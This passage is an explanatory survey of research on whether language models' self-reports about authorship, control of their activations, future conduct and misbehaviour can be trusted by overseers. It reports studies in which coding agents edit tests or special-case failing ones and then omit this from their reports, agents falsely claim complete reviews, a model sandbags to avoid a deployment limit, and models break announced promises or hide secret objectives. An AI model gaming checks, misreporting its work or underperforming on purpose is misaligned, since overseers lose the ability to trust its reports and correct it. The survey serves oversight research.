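A model completes a sentence, and a researcher asks the model whether it wrote a certain word and whether it meant to. The researcher varies whether the model sampled the word or the researcher inserted it, whether the word's concept was active in the model beforehand, and whether the question suggests that someone else may have edited the reply, which gives eight combinations. A second model reads the same text and answers the same questions about the first.

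The hardest combination to produce is a word that the model wrote but did not plan. To get one, the researcher could sample at a high temperature and keep words to which the model had assigned a very low probability and whose concepts did not show up in its activations. They would then insert the same words into the same sentences in fresh runs. In half of the trials with sampled words and half of those with inserted words, they would inject the word's concept into the activations just before the word.

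If the text and activations are the same, the network has no information about whether the sampler or the researcher supplied the word. All three views must therefore predict the same answer in both cases, so each row of this table covers two of the eight combinations.

| Concept active beforehand? | Another writer suggested? | If models consult stored intentions | If they reconstruct from the text | If they say what training rewarded |
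|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Disowns the word | Agrees with the outside reader | Gives the rewarded answer |
| Yes | No | Claims the word | No change | No change |
| No | Yes | Disowns it more often | Disowns it more often, as the outside reader does | Depends on whether training rewarded caution |
| Yes | Yes | Claims it more often than when the concept is inactive | No change from the row above | No change from the row above |

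If the answers depend on who supplied the word, some cue must have revealed the source, like the hidden formatting tags that Claude relied on when it denied writing GPT-5.2's messages. Without such a cue, who wrote the word affects only whether the answer is true.

If the concept affected the model's report, that would favour the stored-intentions view, provided the researcher kept Lindsey's controls for timing and random concepts. If it had no effect, the outside reader would help to separate the other two views. The reports of a model that reconstructs its intentions should match the reader's answers, while those of a model that follows its training should differ in whatever direction training favoured. The researcher could test this only by knowing what training rewarded, or at least by varying whether the word reflects well on the model.

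Existing experiments come close to six of the eight combinations:

| Concept and suggestion | The model wrote it | Someone else inserted it |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive, no other writer suggested | None | Lindsey, without injection |
| Active, no other writer suggested | None | Lindsey, with the matching concept |
| Inactive, another writer suggested | G. and Lindsey, cache swaps that caused false alarms | G. and Lindsey, prefills on an unplanned topic; Wang and colleagues, text against the model's preference |
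| Active, another writer suggested | G. and Lindsey, undisturbed answers; Wang and colleagues, untouched replies | G. and Lindsey, cache swaps that hid a prefill; Wang and colleagues, text that agreed with the model's preference |

The fit is loose because the cache swaps replaced the user's whole request, not just a planned word, and Wang and colleagues changed only the text, so they could not tell whether a concept was active. Four of their models detected insertions better than chance, and three of those were more likely to detect text that argued against their preference than text that agreed with it. All three views can explain this, because such text both departs from the model's plan and looks out of character.

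Both empty cells are cases where the model wrote the word and nobody has suggested otherwise. This is the normal situation when a user asks a chatbot whether it meant what it said. Filling these cells would take more trials than Lindsey used. With 50 trials per cell, two rates near one half can differ by about 20 percentage points by chance, and 400 trials per cell would reduce that to about 7.

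## How much control models have to report

A model's report of control is reliable only if it changes with the control the model has, so researchers have to measure that control independently of the report. A model might generate the sentence "I can keep that word out of my mind" whether or not it has that ability.

### Holding a thought while writing something else

Lindsey tested whether Claude models can control their own activations. He told a model to write out a given sentence, and nothing else, while thinking about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". For comparison, he told it not to think about the word. At each token of the sentence, he measured how closely the model's activations $h$ lined up with the pattern $v$ for the word, which he obtained in the same way as the pattern for "bread":

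$$\cos(h, v) = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

This is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. As a baseline, he took the same measurement with the patterns for unrelated words.

Every model represented the word above baseline when told to think about it, and more strongly than when told not to. In Opus 4.1, the signal spiked at certain tokens, with no obvious pattern. In most models, the word stayed above baseline even when the model was told not to think about it.

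Lindsey got very similar results when, instead of giving the model an order, he told it that it would be rewarded or punished if it thought about aquariums. The difference between the positive and negative versions shrank or disappeared when he changed the condition to "If *I* think about aquariums while you write the sentence", or used remarks such as "I don't often think about aquariums". The model was therefore responding to being encouraged or discouraged, and not just to positive or negative words near "aquariums".

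In the Claude 3 models, the thought's representation was still above baseline in the final layer, which determines the next token, but in Opus 4.1 it had faded to baseline by then. Lindsey compares the Claude 3 pattern to a motor impulse and calls the Opus 4.1 pattern "silent", because it has effectively no influence on what the model writes. However, the older and less capable models typically showed a larger gap between the "think" and "don't think" conditions, so newer models don't have more control in every respect.

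Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, gave 25 open-weight models a similar task. Control scores ranged from 0.059 to 0.538 on a scale of 0 to 1, and they had no clear relation to model size either. Most models could still bring a forbidden concept back down to the level it had when no instruction was given.

In Wegner's white-bear effect, telling people to suppress a thought makes it occur more often than telling them nothing. Telling most Claude models not to think of a word leaves a trace that looks similar, but the prompt names the word, and that alone could leave a trace. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found that merely mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*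 (2026) compared suppression with mention. A concept the model was told to suppress was easier to recover from the activations than one absent from the prompt, but harder than one the prompt simply mentioned. The instruction to suppress a concept therefore seems to weaken its trace without removing it.

Besides holding a word in mind, models can do simple arithmetic while writing unrelated text. In one example from the workspace study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. Its activations showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven", though neither number was in the sentence.

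### Shifting a signal that nobody names

The aquarium prompt specifies exactly what the model should think about. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task. It is adapted from neurofeedback, a technique in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a score computed from it.

They recorded the activations of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on sentences about moral and immoral behaviour. They then picked a direction in those activations and labelled each sentence 1 or 0 according to where it fell along that direction. The model saw up to 256 labelled sentences, which were its only guide to the direction, and did one of three things:

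- It predicted the label of a new sentence (reporting).
- It wrote a sentence that should earn a given label (explicit control).
- It tried to shift its activations towards a given label on a sentence that the researchers had supplied (implicit control).

They measured control by how far apart the two labels pushed the activations:

$$d = \frac{\bar{s}_1 - \bar{s}_0}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{s}_1$ and $\bar{s}_0$ are the model's average positions along the direction when it imitates label 1 and label 0, and $\sigma$ is the typical spread within each group.

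The models improved at both reporting and control with more examples. They did best with the direction that separated moral from immoral sentences, and worse with directions that had no clear meaning and accounted for little of the variation in the activations. Even in reporting, they fell well short of an ideal observer. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor and control only a small part of what their activations encode.

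But explicit control needs no special access. A model that detects that the sentences labelled 1 are about kindness can write another kind sentence, and the words will shift its activations. Control was much weaker when the researchers supplied the sentence. Aoki and colleagues argue that even this weaker effect could come from the model preparing its own kind sentence, which the supplied one then overwrote.

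To remove these routes, Aoki and colleagues told models to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and maximise a score from 0 to 100, without saying what the score measured. In some sessions the score rewarded activations typical of, for example, positive sentences, and in others the opposite. They made 120 comparisons across four models, three topics, five layers and two measures. The difference was statistically significant and in the expected direction in 45 of them, but every effect was small. One model, Qwen3-8B, accounted for 19 of the 45.

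*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the apparent control comes from choosing the right words. One model wrote sentences to raise or lower a score computed from either its own activations or a second model's. The score was scaled so that nearly all ordinary sentences fell within a 100-point range.

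Over 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B moved its own score by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, compared with sessions with random scores. But both moved other models' scores by similar amounts. They were good at finding sentences that scored well, but had no detectable advantage when the activations being scored were their own.

When the researchers kept the sentence the same, seven of ten models showed no control. In the other three, the score differed by at most 2 points between instructions to raise it and instructions to lower it. Telling the models how the score worked rarely helped. These models have at most 32 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. Current models can usually call up a concept the user names, but they can barely change an internal signal they know only through feedback.

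### When an internal state decides the answer

Users care more about whether a model's internal states control its answers. Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues studied this in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) by setting two possible answers against each other. In one prompt, they told the model that, according to Encyclopedia Britannica, Fiat made the Infiniti QX, and then asked who made it. The correct answer is Nissan. The model reasoned in writing before giving a final answer.

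Yalon and colleagues call the internal representation of each candidate answer a "belief". To measure how strong it was, they took the activations from one point in the reasoning and inserted them into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model went on to mention Nissan, that point counted as encoding Nissan. The strength of a belief $b$ is the share of points that encode it:

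$$\mathrm{BD}(b) = \frac{1}{nL}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \psi(h_i^{\ell}, b)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, $L$ is the number of layers, and $\psi$ is 1 if the activations $h_i^{\ell}$ encode $b$ and 0 if they don't. The strength of the true answer minus that of the false one is positive when the true answer is stronger.

For Gemma 3 27B, the median difference was 0.45 when the prompt contained only the question and −0.35 when it also included an assertion of the false answer. For Llama 3.3 70B, it fell from 0.61 to 0.21. Instructions also affected Gemma's difference, which was −0.01 when the model was instructed to trust its own knowledge and −0.49 when it was instructed to treat the user as authoritative. The final answer usually matched whichever belief was stronger.

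To test for a causal link, the researchers took activations that encoded the answer the model had not picked, and kept adding them while it reasoned. Across the factual questions and a second task with ambiguous pronouns, this moved the model's scores for the two answers in the intended direction in 66.7 to 85.4 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent by chance. This is good evidence that the activations influence the answer. But any shift in the intended direction counted as a success, even if the model still gave the same answer, so the figures don't show how often the activations determine it.

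The same study tested whether the models could report these beliefs. Using Ji-An and colleagues' method, it gave them 30 examples labelled low, medium or high, then asked them to label the strength of their own belief on new questions. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Gemma was right 39 to 48 percent of the time. Llama was right 46 to 54 percent of the time on factual questions but only 34 to 35 percent on pronouns.

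When the researchers injected the false answer's activations without changing the text, Gemma's share of "high" labels for that answer rose from 17 to 47 percent. The labels therefore depend on the model's internal state. But a model also processes the question through its activations, so injecting "Fiat" may have much the same effect as a prompt that suggests Fiat more forcefully. The model could respond to such a suggestion without monitoring its beliefs.

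### From plans to promises

Models generally carry out a specific plan that they have just written down. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), a study of models bidding in auctions, reports correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between the bid a model planned and the bid it made. The two bids differed by an average of $0.28 to $0.82, depending on the model family. The models followed their plans even though many of the plans were poor.

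A model's announcements to others can be much less reliable. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three leading models play six games in groups. In each round, a model wrote a private plan, announced what it would do, and then acted. When models didn't do what they had announced, they had usually planned not to. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90 percent of these deviations were already in the private plan. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another, so a model's honesty in one setting is weak evidence of its honesty in another.

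Promises such as "I would never do that" are harder to keep track of, because they cover many situations that haven't arisen yet. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether such statements are about the model that makes them. They measured how 12 models (counting versions with and without reasoning separately) behaved in nine sets of tests, including discrimination, lying under pressure and breaking company policy. They then asked each model to predict its own rates of these behaviours.

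One test measured how often models abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back, separately for each academic subject. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would do so 0 percent of the time in every subject. Across subjects, its actual rates had a correlation of 0.37 with the average rates measured for the other models.

The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates across all tests. Perfect predictions would give a correlation close to 1, depending on how noisy the measurements were.

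| What the predictor saw | The model about itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 when the same model predicted for AI agents in general |
| The model's record in other conditions | 0.19 | 0.28 when Claude Sonnet 4 read the same record |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 when the same model predicted for AI agents in general |

With the exact questions, other models' predictions about *themselves* fitted a model's behaviour even better, at 0.35. A model's predictions also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (0.25 against 0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the predictions reflect a general theory of how AI assistants behave and contain little information about the particular model's own tendencies.

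However, predictions based on the exact questions added a little information beyond the average behaviour of other models. Asking a model about itself had no detectable benefit, but the gap between 0.24 and 0.28 was not statistically significant, so it does not establish that asking made the prediction worse.

Asking models about themselves made their answers more flattering. For harmful behaviour, models that saw only a description put their own rate about 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for AI agents in general. On tests of ability, where a high score looks good, predictions were higher when the question named the model. This matters when a model says "I would never", because a model that denies everything may be roughly right about a rare behaviour, but its denials don't help predict when that behaviour will occur.

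The larger models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were no better at describing themselves than the smaller ones, although the data don't rule out a modest advantage.

Unlike "I would never", the claim "I can stop" is about what a model could do if someone asked, so the obvious test is to ask it to stop. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) reports that models told not to mention a word became more likely to produce it, especially when related text followed the instruction. A sincere-sounding promise to avoid a word could therefore fail because the promise keeps the word in the conversation.

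### What has changed since the first self-prediction results

An earlier result was more favourable. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict features of its own responses to hypothetical prompts, and trained a second model on the same facts about the first. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models predicted their own behaviour better than the second model did, which suggests that they used information beyond those facts. Binder and colleagues found this advantage on simple tasks, but not on more complex ones or on tasks that differed from the training.

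One objection is that similar models predict each other well, and a model is more similar to itself than to any other model. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controlled for this similarity. According to Lindsey's summary, models predicted themselves no better than the similarity would lead us to expect. Lindsey thinks models do have an advantage in predicting themselves, because the predicting model and the predicted model have the same learned concepts, but that this doesn't require them to examine their own processing.

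A newer test did not find even that advantage. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's. Training made the predictions much more accurate, but each model learned to predict the other as accurately as the other predicted itself. Both models are small, and the paper notes that earlier results from a similar setting were mixed.

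Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict the recorded behaviour, but the training changed how they behaved, so a model could accurately describe how it had behaved before training rather than how it behaved now. The skill did not carry over broadly to other behaviours or kinds of question.

They suggest a way to reconcile these findings with Binder's. When a model predicts its response to a single prompt, it may already be computing something close to that response, and training can teach it to base its prediction on that. But the rate at which it lies across hundreds of situations depends on how it would respond to each of them, and no single computation contains that rate.

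### Claimed control and measured control

The table compares the kinds of claim a model might make with what researchers have measured.

| Claim | Measured control | Did the same study collect a matching claim? |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm keeping that word out of my mind" | Partial in most Claude models | No |
| "I can change this internal signal" | At most 2 points on a 100-point scale when the text is fixed | No |
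| "This belief decided my answer" | Strengthening the rival belief moved the scores as intended in 67 to 85% of cases | Only as a label for the belief's strength |
| "I'll bid this amount" | Bids very close to the plan | Yes |
| "I'll do what I announced" | Anything from always to almost never, depending on the game | Yes |
| "I would never do that" | Almost no relation between description-based predictions and behaviour | Yes |
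| "I can stop" | An instruction not to mention a word can make it more likely | No |

Researchers have mostly checked models' claims about what they will do against measurements, not their claims about what they are able to do. None of the copying experiments asked the model afterwards whether it had avoided thinking about aquariums, then compared the answer with its activations in the same trial. Aoki and colleagues recorded activations and answers in the same sessions, but they asked whether the sentence was positive or negative, not whether the model had managed to change anything.

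A model's activations may contain information it could use to report a failure to control its thoughts. The workspace study found the word "damn" in a model's activations when the model failed to suppress a thought, although this doesn't show that the model could have reported the failure.

The claim "I could have answered differently" also hasn't been tested against how much control models have. Researchers can measure this control by changing the instruction, but they would then have to check whether models that make the claim change their answers more often than models that don't. In the button-pressing experiments, researchers could identify people's errors in judging their control only because they knew how much control each person had. For models, researchers could ask the model to rate its success after each copied sentence, then check whether the ratings track its activations or only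 how easy the instruction sounds.

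## What oversight can rest on such reports

Researchers have barely begun to check models' claims of control, but people who supervise AI systems already use them in four main ways. They read the account an agent gives when it finishes a job, question models after something has gone wrong, ask models how they would behave in future, and interview models about the models' own interests. How much supervisors have to rely on a model's answer depends on what other evidence could settle the question.

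| Use | The transcript | The activations | Repeated trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's closing account | Settles which actions it took | Seldom needed | Can't settle what happened in one session |
| Questions after an incident | Shows what happened, but often not why | Can reveal a cause if researchers alter them | Show which changes would have prevented it |
| Statements about future conduct | Shows only past conduct | Little direct use so far | The best evidence, if they resemble the future situation |
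| Interviews about interests | Shows whether the answers agree with each other | Could support an answer | Show whether the answers are stable, but not whether they are true |

An agent's closing account is the easiest report to replace with other evidence. On OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues could expose false claims of a complete review by checking what the agents' tools had returned. The account is still useful as a list of things to check. The procedure in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* starts by collecting everything the agent told the user about what it had done, what worked and what it had tested, including statements in the notes it attached to code changes, but leaves out honest hedges such as "I couldn't verify X".

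After an incident, the transcript shows what an agent did but may not explain why. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave five models 20 small coding tasks that they could not complete honestly. Each task had a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. The researchers told the agent to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, but also told it the task would be accepted when every test passed.

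Two Claude models never cheated. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86 percent of episodes, Qwen in 69 percent and DeepSeek in 65 percent. They either edited the tests or wrote a special case for the faulty one. These three models recognised the conflict in their reasoning 95 percent of the time, but clearly disclosed it in their reports only 27 percent of the time. An investigator would therefore have learned much more from the reasoning than from the reports.

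Ozer and Nti then added one sentence to the instructions saying that the specification took priority over the tests, and no model cheated in any of 280 further episodes. Unclear instructions apparently caused much of the cheating, but the models should still have disclosed it.

The same study shows that a model's statements about its future conduct can be a poor guide to what it will do. In written dilemmas, models answering as themselves chose a shortcut once in 700 answers, and GPT-5.6 never did. The comparison with the coding tasks isn't exact, though, because the dilemmas presented an honest option and a shortcut side by side, whereas in the coding tasks the models had to come up with the shortcut themselves.

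Trials can mislead too. Blandfort and Pawar had new scenarios written from descriptions of their tests and measured what each model did in them. A model's behaviour in the new scenarios correlated only weakly with its behaviour on the original tests, at 0.14 on average. The average behaviour of *other* models on the original tests predicted it much better, at 0.53. For an overseer, how closely a trial matches the real situation may matter more than whether it tests the right model.

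Interviews about a model's interests are the hardest to check, because researchers have no agreed way to establish independently whether a model has any.

### A second answer, rewarded only for honesty

If ordinary training rewards reports that look successful, one remedy is to give honest reports a reward of their own. OpenAI calls its version of this "confessions". It works as follows:

1. The model answers a request as usual, and a grader scores the answer for correctness, helpfulness, safety and so on.
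2. A system message asks the model for a confession about that answer.
3. The model lists the instructions the answer should have satisfied, both stated and implied. It assesses whether the answer satisfied each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
4. A separate grader scores the confession for honesty and completeness.
5. Training applies this score to the confession alone. Admitting to cheating raises the confession's score and leaves the main answer's score as it was.

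Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to a tip line that rewards wrongdoers for turning themselves in and lets them keep the proceeds of the crime. They accept that a model could fool the grader of its confession as well as the grader of its task, but argue that doing so would seldom earn more reward. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a coding task properly and a 50 percent chance of passing by a trick, so the trick earns more on average. Denying the trick in the confession might also succeed half the time. But the model can instead show how the trick worked, and if the grader accepts that more than half the time, confessing earns more than denying.

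The argument holds only if the truth is easy to report and verify. This is more plausible for deliberate cheating than for honest mistakes, since a model can't report a mistake it hasn't detected. OpenAI did find that most missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from errors the model had not detected.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way, then tested it on different tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average across these tests, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases.

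In a separate experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader for both the model's main answers and its confessions. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length. As training went on, the grader missed more of these failures in the main answers, yet the model came to confess nearly all of them. This is encouraging, but a miscounted sentence is about the easiest kind of failure to admit and verify, so we can learn little from the experiment about misconduct that leaves no such evidence.

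Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. After training, a model that had misbehaved was more likely to say outright that it had failed an objective, and less likely to say that it was unsure. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because it rarely confessed to misbehaviour in those cases even before this round.

Results seemed to get worse on one test of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. The model had been given a reason to do badly, since a score above 50 percent would stop its deployment. In most of the missed cases, it admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues consider these cases borderline, but an overseer would most want to know the motive.

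Instead of relying on confessions, people could read a model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, but Barak and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary. Confessions still worked when the model had written no reasoning, so they might also work for models whose reasoning people can't read. But a confession answers a fixed set of questions, and a model may answer them honestly without revealing a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

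In a preliminary comparison, a monitoring model often did worse when given confessions than when given the reasoning, though confessions helped on some tests. Several of the tests were poorly suited to confessions because they measured whether a hint had influenced the answer, which is not wrongdoing.

Barak and colleagues also suggest that a model may confess more accurately about its own answer than about another model's, because it can draw on activations from when it wrote the answer. They have not tested this. A test would help to show whether models use stored states or reread the transcript when they report on their own behaviour.

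OpenAI describes confession training as a proof of concept, done at a relatively small scale. It reveals misbehaviour but doesn't prevent it, and still makes mistakes. *Split Personality Training* (2026) raises the concern that confession training changes the same weights that do the main task, so it could make the model worse at that task. Its alternative puts the honest reporting in an add-on that stays switched off while the model does the main task.

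### Learning to admit small mistakes

*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) reports striking results from training GPT-4.1 on only 770 short conversations. In each, the model answered a school-level question and then said whether its answer had been true. In half of them, the answer was wrong and the model admitted it.

They then gave the model longer tasks with a secret objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when they cost far more, and told it to keep the objective confidential. Without the training, GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret objective. With the training, it nearly always confessed, and when it had no such objective, it confessed in at most 1 percent of cases.

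However, the model was reporting what its prompt had told it to do, whether or not it had succeeded. An overseer who could see the full prompt would not need the model's report. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method might not work on objectives a model picked up in training, where there is no prompt to read.

In another version, they left the agent untrained and questioned a trained copy about the agent's transcripts. The copy was only slightly worse at detecting a secret objective. So most of this ability doesn't require access to the states of the model that did the work, which is what the reconstruction view would predict. The training also made the model less likely to obey its system instructions when they conflicted with a user, which it did in 61 percent of cases, down from 72 percent.

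### How often a guilty model denies it

In OpenAI's results, the model misbehaved and did not confess in 4.4 percent of all cases. This figure is easily confused with the share of misbehaving cases in which the model did not confess, which can be much larger.

Suppose 44 of 1,000 cases, or 4.4 percent, are unconfessed misbehaviour. The model concealed 8.8 percent of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved 500 times, but 44 percent if it misbehaved only 100 times. The 4.4 percent is the same either way, so it can't show how far to trust a model that might have done something wrong.

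In OverclaimBench, agents falsely claimed a complete review in 35.9 percent of all runs, and in 52.8 percent of the runs in which they had left files unread. A company can use the first figure to estimate how often it will receive a false report, but an investigator who already suspects that an agent skipped files needs the second.

Even the second figure doesn't say how likely it is that a model has misbehaved, given that it denies it. That also depends on how common misbehaviour is:

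$$P(\text{misbehaved} \mid \text{denial}) = \frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Here $p$ is the base rate of misbehaviour, $c$ is the share of misbehaviour cases in which the model confesses, and $f$ is the share of other cases in which it confesses falsely. The numerator is the rate of false denials, and the denominator is the rate of all denials.

Li and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of $c$. They report an average F1 score of 0.98, a measure that combines missed and false confessions. With equal numbers of guilty and innocent cases and a false-confession rate of 1 percent, this works out at $c \approx 0.97$. If we assume that 10 percent of sessions involve misbehaviour, then

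$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.03}{0.10 \times 0.03 + 0.90 \times 0.99} = \frac{0.003}{0.894} \approx 0.3\%$$

A denial from this model would reduce the chance of misbehaviour from 10 percent to about a third of 1 percent.

The next table repeats the calculation for other values, keeping $f$ at 1 percent. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling at a rate of 1.8 percent in public coding sessions, and 67.9 percent is the rate of incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. For OverclaimBench, failing to mention the gap counts as a denial, and the value of $f$ is an assumption. The figures come from different models and different kinds of misbehaviour, so the results only illustrate the formula and don't estimate the risk from any real system.

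| Confession rate when guilty ($c$) | $p$ = 1.8% | $p$ = 10% (assumed) | $p$ = 67.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, GPT-4.1 after training to admit mistakes | 0.06% | 0.3% | 6% |
| 0.50 (assumed) | 0.9% | 5.3% | 52% |
| 0.196, agents on OverclaimBench | 1.5% | 8.3% | 63% |
| 0, GPT-4.1 before that training | 1.8% | 10.1% | 68% |

In the bottom two rows, a denial gives the overseer almost no information. The right-hand column resembles an investigation where there is already good reason for suspicion. There, even the best-trained model's denial has a 6 percent chance of being false.

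The change from the first row to the second is the most worrying. Suppose a developer measures a confession rate of 0.97 in testing, but the rate falls to 0.50 in situations unlike the tests. With $p$ at 10 percent, the chance that a denial is false rises about sixteenfold, from 0.3 to 5.3 percent, but the denials would read the same. The share of sessions with a confession would fall from 10.6 to 5.9 percent, which the developer might well mistake for an improvement in behaviour.

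### Why the confession rate may not hold

The confession rate can vary even when the task stays the same. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small Qwen model 20 times, changing only the random seed. The model had to combine four numbers to reach a target, and training rewarded it only for succeeding. The 20 versions were similarly capable, solving between 34 and 49 percent of the problems, but they admitted anywhere from 25.7 to 90.3 percent of their failures.

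Tiny differences in training led to very different disclosure rates. Feng and colleagues saved one model halfway through training and continued from that point ten times, with different random sampling each time. The final disclosure rates ranged from 11 to 88 percent. Rates also varied widely for larger models, although their ability to solve the problems varied more too.

Feng and colleagues think the rate drifts because training doesn't specify when the model should admit failure. They found the same drift in a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question." When no rule governed the phrase, its frequency after training ranged from 0 to 90 percent. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the model should use it, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end. This supports rewarding disclosure explicitly, as confession training does. It also means developers should measure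 the confession rate again after every round of training, because the old figure may not apply to the new model.

False confessions make a model's confession much weaker evidence of a hidden trait, but they hardly affect the evidence from a denial. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, questioned a Llama model with no hidden trait as a control. When pressed to name a goal, the model often made one up, such as maximising user engagement or promoting its fictional developer. These inventions produced false-confession rates of up to 16.5 percent for two of the 14 traits the researchers were looking for, and the rate was at most 1.5 percent for the other twelve. The model already invented such goals before the researchers trained it, so most of the effect came from the question.

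If $p$ is 10 percent and $c$ is 97 percent, a confession is true about 92 percent of the time when $f$ is 1 percent, but only about 40 percent of the time when $f$ is 16.5 percent. An investigator who demands to know a model's secret goal may therefore cause many of the confessions that are then treated as evidence of one.

### Training on answers that researchers can check

For some questions, no one can measure $c$ or $f$, because no one knows the right answer. This is the difficulty with interviews about a model's interests. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, think that a language model's statement "I am in pain" is currently no evidence of pain, since the model may be imitating human writing or repeating what post-training rewarded. They propose a way to make such statements more informative:

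1. Train the model to answer many questions about itself whose answers researchers can check. Examples are whether it wrote a certain text, how it would answer a given question, and how accurate it is on a topic.
2. Test it on kinds of question that the training left out.
3. If it does well, ask about things that researchers can't check, such as whether it has preferences.

To limit other influences on the model's answers, Perez and Long suggest removing text about consciousness from the training data, or at least labelling it, and neither rewarding nor penalising the model for claiming to have feelings. They would also train a control model only on questions that it can answer from outside knowledge. If the model trained on questions about itself were more likely than the control to claim a preference, the difference would reflect what it had learned from those questions.

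They would then ask each question in several ways, including leading questions that point in opposite directions, and compare models that differ only in details such as the order of the training examples. Inconsistent answers would show that the reports are unreliable, but not that the model has no interests. They point out that a parrot that says both "I can feel pain" and "I cannot feel pain" may well be able to feel pain.

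Perez and Long acknowledge that the training might create the states it is supposed to detect. For example, if developers reward a model both for telling the truth and for claiming a certain preference, the model can satisfy both only by having the preference. They also acknowledge that the whole proposal depends on the training carrying over from questions with known answers to questions without them, which they could only hope would happen.

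Geiping tested a related idea in October 2026 by training models to report which of their expert subnetworks had ranked highest for a word. Each layer of these models sends a token to only a few of its experts. Training changes which experts a layer uses, so he recomputed the correct answer at every step.

The main model had 32 experts per layer. Geiping compared it with chance and with a lookup table that gave the most common answer for the same word and layer, which is roughly what an outsider could learn without seeing the model's activations.

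| What the model reported about a word | Chance | Lookup table | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked expert | 3.1% | 19.0% | 62.8% |
| Expert at a given rank | 3.1% | 8.6% | 26.5% |
| Top expert's share of the weight | 1.0% | 5.6% | 8.4% |
| Likeliest next token that did not in fact follow | under 0.01% | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| How uncertain it was about the next token | 5.6% | 21.8% | 53.8% |
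| Layer at which its prediction settled | 4.2% | 40.2% | 42.1% |

A version trained only on the first question reached 70.5 percent accuracy. It was right 62.5 percent of the time even when the lookup table was wrong, so it had learned more than which expert usually handles which word. But models don't learn every internal fact equally well, and on the last question in the table, the trained model was barely better than the lookup table.

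Geiping also forced the model to use different experts from the ones it had chosen. Its reports usually remained more accurate than chance, although it had never seen such changes in training. This suggests that the reports depend at least partly on the routing itself. However, when two experts were so nearly tied that rounding differences decided between them, the model could name the pair but only guess which one had been selected.

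The new skill carried over to very little else. On a test of honesty, the original model scored 76.3 percent and the trained versions scored between 76.7 and 80.1. Their ability to predict their own behaviour hardly changed either. One version reported 20.6 percent of injected thoughts, up from zero, but it also reported a thought in 34.9 percent of trials where none had been injected. The clearest change was that the models claimed human attributes, such as a body, less often.

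These models were small and trained on a narrow set of questions, whereas Perez and Long wanted a broad one, so the result doesn't refute their proposal. But it shows that a model can become good at reporting checkable facts about itself without its other self-reports becoming more reliable. Until someone shows that the improvement can extend to those other reports, success on checkable questions is a poor reason to believe a model's answers about its interests.

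### Rules for questioning a model

An overseer should check claims about actions against logs that the agent cannot alter, since some agents have faked tool calls. More capable models need the same checks. When Smyth and colleagues compared models within the Claude and GPT families, the more capable ones were no more likely to report that they had left files unread.

It is also better to ask a model about its work before showing it the outcome. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim successful runs than failed ones, so a model that knows the result has a cue to the expected answer. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) illustrates the problem with asking afterwards. Six models tried to tell which answer a 17-year-old had written, then explained their reasoning after learning the truth. They blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions, yet the model that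 described its own bias most fluently also showed that bias most strongly. Neither study compared asking before with asking after, so this rule is a sensible but untested inference.

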